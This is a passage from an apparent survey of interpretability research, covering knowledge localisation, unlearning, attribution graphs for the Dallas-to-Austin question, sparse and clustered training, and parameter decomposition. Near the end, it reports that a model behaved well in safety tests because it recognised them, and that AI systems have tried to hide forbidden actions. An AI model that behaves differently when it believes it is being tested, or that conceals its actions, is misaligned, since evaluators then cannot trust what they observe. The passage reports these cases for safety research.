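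A trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". An edit to a single layer has to work for all three wordings, so the layer traced with any one of them may not be the right one to edit.

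### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues had earlier tried to locate facts more precisely. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), they proposed that a few neurons express each fact, and reported that suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed how strongly the model expressed it. They worked with fill-in-the-blank sentences and gave each neuron a weight by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $h_j$ and adding up the effects on the right answer's probability $P$:

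$$w_j = h_j\int_0^1 P'(\gamma h_j)\,d\gamma = P(h_j) - P(0)$$

Here $P'$ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation. Only one neuron changes at a time, so the integral equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero. The weight therefore has the usual weaknesses of zero ablation, including its failure to detect backup neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search used for facts to grammar. The search keeps neurons that score highly across many prompts and adjusts the threshold until two to five remain, so the small number is partly a result of the method. In the language model BERT, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the same measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons found for it were in the same upper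 layers.

Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected from its label. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons capture patterns of word use. Suppressing the neurons also had a limited effect on the model's choices, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of its grammatical decisions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time.

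ROME changes answers far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits also depend on the prompt's wording. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that each direction of a fact needs its own edit.

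Whether such a pattern counts as "knowledge" depends partly on how one defines the word, but the failures matter more because they contradict what the label predicts. If a component stored the fact that dentists treat toothache, changing it should also affect "tooth pain", and it didn't. A fact also isn't usually controlled by a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, even though each was readable.

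### Hiding a fact and erasing it

Replacing an answer only requires making the new one more likely than the old. Unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, is harder because the model may retain the old information even after its answer changes. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by changing which sports three language models associated with certain athletes. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes, then tested them on the other half. When the edited components had been chosen by causal tracing, up to 63 per cent of the lost accuracy returned.

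Guo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and edited the layers of neurons where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. After these edits, retraining recovered only about 20 per cent. After edits guided by tracing, however, the classifiers could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100 per cent accuracy. This suggests that weights based on the final answer had favoured components that turn the fact into an answer, so the edits left the fact itself available for retraining to recover.

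This comparison doesn't show whether it is necessary to change the parameters that store a fact, because nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores one. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) produced the strongest evidence that it isn't. They planted facts about fictitious authors in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by training only the output lists of a random 10 per cent of the neurons. They then removed the facts by changing either those same lists or an equal number chosen at random from elsewhere.

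Knowing where the facts were stored made no significant difference with any of the four unlearning methods tested. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 after changes to the planted region and 0.625 after changes to the other region, on a measure that rewards forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the rest. Changing either region could also bring the outputs of the neuron layers about equally close to those of a model that had never learned the facts.

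In the strongest opposing result, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in known parameters of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tested three existing unlearning methods. They measured precision as how often a method's changes favored a parameter in the right region over one outside it, with 0.5 being chance. In the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515 on email addresses. A simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

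The best existing method, SimNPO, initially hid the email addresses almost as well as the method that was given the location. Boglioni and colleagues then attacked the models by retraining them on other people's details and asking for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The method that was given the location leaked the fewest addresses in both models, but SimNPO resisted the attack just as well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

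These results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues scored models' outputs after unlearning, and many different changes can suppress an answer. Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether retraining could restore the information, and its location is more likely to matter for that test. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely alter the parameters that encode a concept, while directly ablating those parameters removes the knowledge and makes it harder to recover by attack.

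The evidence that location matters for erasure is still incomplete. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compare a method that uses the fact's location with different methods that don't, so some of the first method's advantage may come from other differences between the methods. Applying the same method to a random region of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did for ordinary forgetting, and then repeating the attack would settle this. Both teams also planted their facts in a restricted region, whereas ordinary training can spread a fact across the whole model.

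### Choosing a weight for the job

An importance weight is most useful for predicting the effects of the kind of change used to compute it. COAR's weights led to successful edits of image classifiers because they estimated the effect of removing components, which is also how the edits worked. Causal tracing restores activity in a damaged run, while ROME rewrites parameters in an intact model, so a high tracing effect is only indirect evidence about where ROME will succeed. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, even matching the editing task closely to the tracing task helped only a little.

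An editor who only wants to change an answer can avoid the problem by trying the edit at several layers and measuring the results, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does. Erasing a fact requires testing more than the answer. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the most durable edits came from finding where the athlete's sport first became readable, which a weight based only on the final answer doesn't measure.

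## How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

A language model might complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first looking up that Dallas is in Texas, then using that result to look up the capital of Texas, Austin. It might instead have memorised the whole answer from similar sentences in its training data. The output is "Austin" in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

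Anthropic researchers traced this question through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 using learned features, and a team from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce traced it through Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 using plain neurons. Both teams found components for "Texas" between the question and the answer.

### A replacement model made of learned features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by building a substitute for the model's neurons. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what each layer of neurons adds to the residual stream. The transcoder consists of learned features. Each one reads the residual stream at a single layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

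$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

Here $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the transcoder's imitation of the output of layer $\ell$, $a_k$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds the parameters that turn those activations into output. Training penalises differences between the imitation and the real output. It also penalises having many features active at once, so only about a hundred are active on each token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

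Replacing the neurons with these features produces a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. Still, small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them, and a copy that often gives a different answer can't explain how the original reached its own.

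They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also keep the normalising factors and attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) fixed at their values from the original run. This "local replacement model" reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

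### Edges and error nodes

Fixing the attention patterns and normalising factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication. An attribution graph maps these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens, and "error nodes", which stand for the corrections that the researchers added back. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

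$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The edges that enter a feature add up to its total input:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for saying the name of a capital, and 0.5 from error nodes. Half of its total input of 4.0 comes from the Texas feature, and an eighth comes from the error nodes, which represent activity that the transcoder failed to capture. Researchers can't label error nodes, and can't trace them further back because they have no incoming edges, so these nodes only show how much of the explanation is missing.

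The weight of an edge also differs from the effect of removing its source, because a transcoder feature switches off completely when its input is below a threshold. In the example, the edge from the capital feature to the "Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5, so removing the capital feature lowers the input of the "Austin" feature from 4.0 to 2.5. If the threshold is 3.0, the activation of the "Austin" feature then falls from 4.0 to 0.

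Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature, group features with similar roles into "supernodes", and draw a simplified diagram of these groups.

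### Putting California in place of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group they named "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut at the same time.

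The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. After fixing the feature groups and their labels, they inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals.

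Some of this agreement is automatic. The technique holds activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which blocks indirect effects before that layer, so any changes the researchers see there are bound to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. The inhibition is also extreme because it gives these features negative activations, which they never have on ordinary prompts. This could produce the kind of drift that Grant and colleagues warned about.

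Swapping features between two prompts provides better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features inhibited and the California ones activated, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage could have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it would hardly have made it name the capital of the state whose features had been activated. The test also goes beyond the data used to draw the Dallas graph. Other swaps worked too, though some needed stronger activation when the new features represented a place other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

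A forceful swap could override the model's normal route, just as edits to early layers can override a fact that later layers supply. This is less likely here because inhibiting "Dallas" made the model name other states' capitals without anyone adding a new state.

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Failures can be hard to interpret. For example, the team found that the model often chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. Features for the planned word appeared in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

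### Tracing neurons with RelP

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power, and the result still leaves errors. Researchers can avoid both problems by tracing the model's own neurons, provided that the circuits are small enough to study. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B using RelP, a method that gives each neuron $v$ an importance weight on prompt $x$:

$$w_v = v(x)\cdot\frac{\partial m(M_{\text{rep}},x)}{\partial v}$$

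Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and $m$ is the chosen measure of the output, such as a logit difference. The last factor is the rate at which $m$ changes with the neuron's activation. CODEC also multiplies activation by this rate, for image filters, but RelP computes the rate in a simplified copy of the model, $M_{\text{rep}}$, which treats some quantities as constants. If there is a matching second prompt, the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts replaces $v(x)$.

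| Operation | Calculation | What RelP treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i/\sqrt{\epsilon+\overline{x^2}}$ | the whole denominator |
| SiLU, a function inside each neuron | $x_i\cdot\sigma(x_i)$ | $\sigma(x_i)$, a number between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}v_k$ | $A_{qk}$, the share of attention each token gets |

Holding $\sigma$ constant makes the credit given to SiLU's input equal its output. For example, if the input is 2, then $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true rate of change at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives a credit of 2.18, which is more than the output. With $\sigma$ held constant, the rate is 0.88 and the credit is 1.76, the same as the output.

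Multiplication needs another correction. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, the ordinary calculation gives each number credit for the full 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves each credit to 6, so the credits add up to 12. Together, these rules keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. They change only how the researchers calculate the rates, so the copy still produces the same answers as the original.

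Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement. They chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each sentence type and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs in the original model. A circuit of learned features had to be about as large to do equally well. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten.

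Neurons may have compared so badly with learned features in earlier studies because those studies used the individual numbers in a layer's output as their units. Each of those numbers mixes the effects of all the neurons in the layer. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from those outputs.

The connections between neurons are much harder to prune. Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and pruned the connections between them, but they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

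### Twenty-three neurons out of 257

Arora and colleagues then traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. This time, $m$ was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron whose weight was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. For the Dallas question, that left 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

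| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | not given |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The examples come from automatic descriptions of each neuron, and some fit the group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, so the group may represent something closer to "a city in Texas".

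To test the groups, Arora and colleagues steered each one by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

The "state" neurons had passed the same threshold as the others, so a high importance weight doesn't guarantee control over the answer. This may be partly due to the choice of $m$. Suppose a group of neurons adds 1 point to each of the five highest logits. The group adds 5 points to the sum and gets a high weight, but it doesn't change the lead "Austin" has over its rivals. Redundancy could have the same result, if other neurons also encode that the question is about a state. Using the logit difference between "Austin" and one rival as $m$ would fix the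 problem with the sum, but not the redundancy.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group strongly affected the model's answers. Its description is about the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron probably helps determine whether the model goes on from the state to the capital at all. It can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it has the same effect for many states.

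The six groups closely match those Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different components. This match supports the two-step account, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose their 23 neurons, and they left out the other 234. It would be more convincing if an automatic procedure produced similar groups.

### Letting a program choose the groups

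In a follow-up, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the descriptions. For each neuron, their program records which words in the prompt contribute to its activation and which possible answers the neuron raises or lowers. It then compares neurons in pairs:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ measures how similar the two neurons' inputs are, $b$ measures how similar their effects on the answers are, and any negative value counts as zero. The program averages $S$ over all the prompts in which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons respond to "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely, so $b$ is −0.5. A plain average would be 0.2, but this formula gives 0. The program therefore tends to put the two in different groups, which stops their effects from cancelling when a researcher steers a group.

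A clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into groups, and language models write a description of each group. The researchers have to choose the number of groups themselves, and they chose 64 for the questions about capitals. They then switched off one group at a time while the model answered the Dallas question.

| Group switched off | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" has a probability of 96.5% |
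| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

Most of the other groups made little difference when switched off alone, even though their neurons had also passed the threshold. Switching off the last group in the table made the right answer more likely. The probability of "Austin" rose by only 1.9 percentage points, but the odds in its favour more than doubled, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1.

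Language models also proved good at describing groups. Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model describe groups that people had already chosen, giving both the same information. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. For the words that activate a group, the two did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model. For the group's effect on the answers, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65.

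In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model a short description of each learned feature in a graph and asked it to group the features. Grouping them by hand can take one or two hours per graph, while their method costs a few cents for a heavily pruned graph.

The test covered 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. The language model that found the groups could see each question, so it may have found a "Texas" group partly because the question implied one. Steering was used to check this. Suppressing the intermediate group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made that answer more likely, even on questions that Gemma 2 had originally got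 wrong. The Dallas graph therefore seems to show a mechanism that Gemma 2 uses quite generally for such questions.

Patel and colleagues also ran the method on Gemma 2's neurons. It grouped only 21.6 per cent of the neurons, compared with 60.2 per cent of the learned features, which they take as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. But the neuron graphs were more than three times as large, and the method grouped slightly more neurons than features per graph (32 against 27), so the low percentage could partly reflect weaker pruning.

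The method of Patel and colleagues has a more serious weakness, which showed up in arithmetic. Its groups can be coherent and easy to label without explaining how the model reached its answer. Earlier research had found that language models add two numbers along two parallel paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the result. But when Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 sums, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names describing any step of the calculation. Most were named after digits or symbols in the question. The groups still did well on a standard test of whether their members belong together, in which a language model was given a group's description and picked the one feature out of ten that belonged to it 87 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing.

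### Why the model looked at Dallas

The Claude and Llama graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what an attention head copied from "Dallas" to a later word, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Dallas" and that full attention would add 5 points to the score of "Austin". The head then adds 4 points. Suppose also that an earlier feature detects that the question is about a place and causes most of this attention. Without the feature, the share would fall to 0.1, and the head would add only 0.5 points. Removing the feature would therefore lower the score of "Austin" by 3.5 points, but the graph doesn't attribute this effect to the feature, because the calculation holds the share at 0.8.

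When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had very little influence in their graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

Fixing attention would leave a much larger gap in the explanation of the name task in GPT-2 small, because the S-inhibition heads in that circuit work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John", which is the main thing the circuit explains. The gap is smaller for the Dallas question because it mentions only one city.

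Attention patterns and error nodes also change from prompt to prompt, so each graph explains a single answer. Patel and colleagues tested whether automation could make it practical to study many graphs. They annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the ten that passed. Two seemed worth reporting, including one for the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and when the model wrote more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently started to plan the river's name. For most of the other 998 graphs, nobody has checked whether the groups describe what the model did.

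### From reverse-engineering to safety work

The leading laboratories have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how the company's interpretability team switched from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. The team was disappointed with the progress of the older approach, including its own work. It found that most existing methods work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, long written reasoning and extended tasks with tools.

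Several of the technical obstacles it lists also affect the Dallas graphs. Learned features still reproduce a model's activity with significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team had also expected classifiers built on learned features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but in most cases they didn't.

Partial understanding had already proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Learned features worked no better. Google DeepMind takes this as an argument for trying simple methods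 first and judging research by how well it performs on practical tasks, though it still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of detail.

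One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer reveal what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have already caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did and be able to explain it to the public.

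Individual neurons can still help with this kind of work. Shone and Dunlap, who argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier research assumed, studied models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Examining neurons helped them show that most of the unlearning methods had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

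## Networks trained so that their parts separate

Engineers trained GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict text without trying to make them easy to take apart, so researchers have to look for separate functions in networks that may not have any. Some researchers have therefore trained networks under constraints meant to push each function into its own piece, or rewritten a finished network's parameters as a sum of simple pieces. These pieces are easier to list than the parts of an ordinary network, but it is still hard to show that the network uses them as the list implies.

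### Forcing most parameters to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, with almost all of these connections missing. ("Weight" in the title means a parameter, not a measure of importance.)

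After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest parameters in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They then pruned the model by training masks, as Edge Pruning does, but over nodes instead of edges. A node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. They trained the masks to reduce the error on the task rather than the difference from the full model's output, and held excluded nodes at their average activation over the training text. They aimed for a loss of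 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Nine connections for a quotation mark

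A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons near the start of the model read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The head's query at the last token is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever it is.
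3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last token. A positive number there raises the score of a double mark, and a negative number raises the score of a single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the opening mark and that the second neuron outputs 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one. The head then writes 1.8 or −1.8. Importance weights would show that the model depends on both neurons. The circuit also shows that the first neuron determines where the head attends and the second determines what it copies.

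These two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training code.

Gao and colleagues also studied how a model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens without more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would probably close only one by mistake.

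The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs that were not used to find it. The account is simplified, though, because Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

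### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix do little to speed them up. In a model of fixed size, adding zeros makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero parameters gives both smaller circuits and better predictions.

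Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

At the sizes that do work, even single parameters can be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one parameter can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so it may still need a different importance weight for each behaviour.

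### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd version of the pronoun task. The model had to continue a phrase about a named person with "is" if the name was a man's and "when" if it was a woman's, instead of "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The model had no reason to learn such a rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

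Parts also changed roles in circuits for sensible tasks. One node was negative for women's names in the pruned model but positive for men's names in the full model. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond to names.

The clearest failure came from a simplified version of the name task. In "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori ran the search 100 times on prompts with one man and one woman, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On prompts with two men or two women, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the 77 circuits scored close to zero. These circuits probably used a different rule, choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. Both rules give the right answer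 on every prompt with one man and one woman, so the search could not distinguish between them.

Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros and suspects that averages, which Gao and colleagues used, might have given more faithful circuits. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task could have had around 100 nodes. The criticism is of the pruning, not of sparse training. It is also weaker against the bracket circuit than against circuits supported only by a low task loss, because the bracket circuit predicted the full model's mistakes with long lists, which an invented circuit would have been unlikely to do.

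### Networks trained in clusters

Another approach is to keep most connections but discourage those that run between groups of neurons. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure how well a layer separates with a number called clusterability:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the parameter that connects neuron $i$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next. If two connections inside clusters have a strength of 3 and two between clusters have a strength of 1, then $C$ is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Complete separation gives 1, and a random division into $k$ clusters gives about $1/k$. An ordinary image classifier scored only about 0.6 when an algorithm divided it into two clusters, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

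Golechha and colleagues therefore added clusterability to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

The first term measures prediction errors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to separation. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, so it pushes $C$ up. The researchers arbitrarily assigned neurons to four clusters of equal size. A small transformer trained this way on a simple arithmetic task reached complete separation and still solved the task.

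Golechha and colleagues tested what the clusters did by switching them off one at a time and by running the network with only one switched on. In a classifier that sorted small pictures into ten classes, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups of neurons in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes, so the penalty wasn't responsible for the specialisation.

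The results were weaker in language models. When the researchers trained Gemma further on chemistry questions, its clusters did not specialise in kinds of question with or without the penalty, and the model trained with the penalty performed worse. For 80 per cent of the text samples used with GPT-2, no cluster could predict the answer by itself.

Training in clusters made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues used ACDC to find a circuit for each class in the image classifier. On average, circuits in the ordinary version had 61 per cent more parameters than those in the clustered version. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different clusters, so removing those connections cannot account for the difference.

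Separate wiring therefore does not guarantee separate functions. If a network consisted of two identical halves with no connections between them, and their outputs were averaged at the end, its clusterability would be 1. Yet both halves would do the same job, and removing either would not change the output. Clusterability measures only where the connections go. The penalty also applies to one matrix at a time, so signals from different clusters can mix elsewhere in the network.

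### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Findings about specially trained networks are of limited use if ordinary networks work differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary model that was already trained and had the same number of layers. At each layer, a small translator called a bridge converts the ordinary model's activity into the sparse model's, and another converts in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards reproducing the ordinary model's predictions when a run starts in one model and switches to the other through a bridge.

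The researchers could then change a readable node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. They used a prompt with a double quotation mark and set a node that distinguishes double from single marks to its value for a single mark. Carrying this change over sharply raised the ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

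As with other steering, this doesn't show that the ordinary model normally reaches its answers through the same circuit. Both kinds of model made the bracket error, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism. Sparse and ordinary models also predict largely the same tokens poorly, although they could do so for different reasons.

### Splitting a finished network's parameters

Parameter decomposition avoids the need for a bridge because it works on a finished, ordinary network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version called VPD, developed mainly at Goodfire. It writes each parameter matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a small remainder:

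$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the incoming activity points in the direction $v_c$, then writes that multiple of $u_c$. For example, if $v_c$ is (1, 0), $u_c$ is (0, 2) and the incoming activity is (3, 4), the part measures 3 and writes (0, 6). ROME also adds a part of this form when it edits a fact in a network, such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris.

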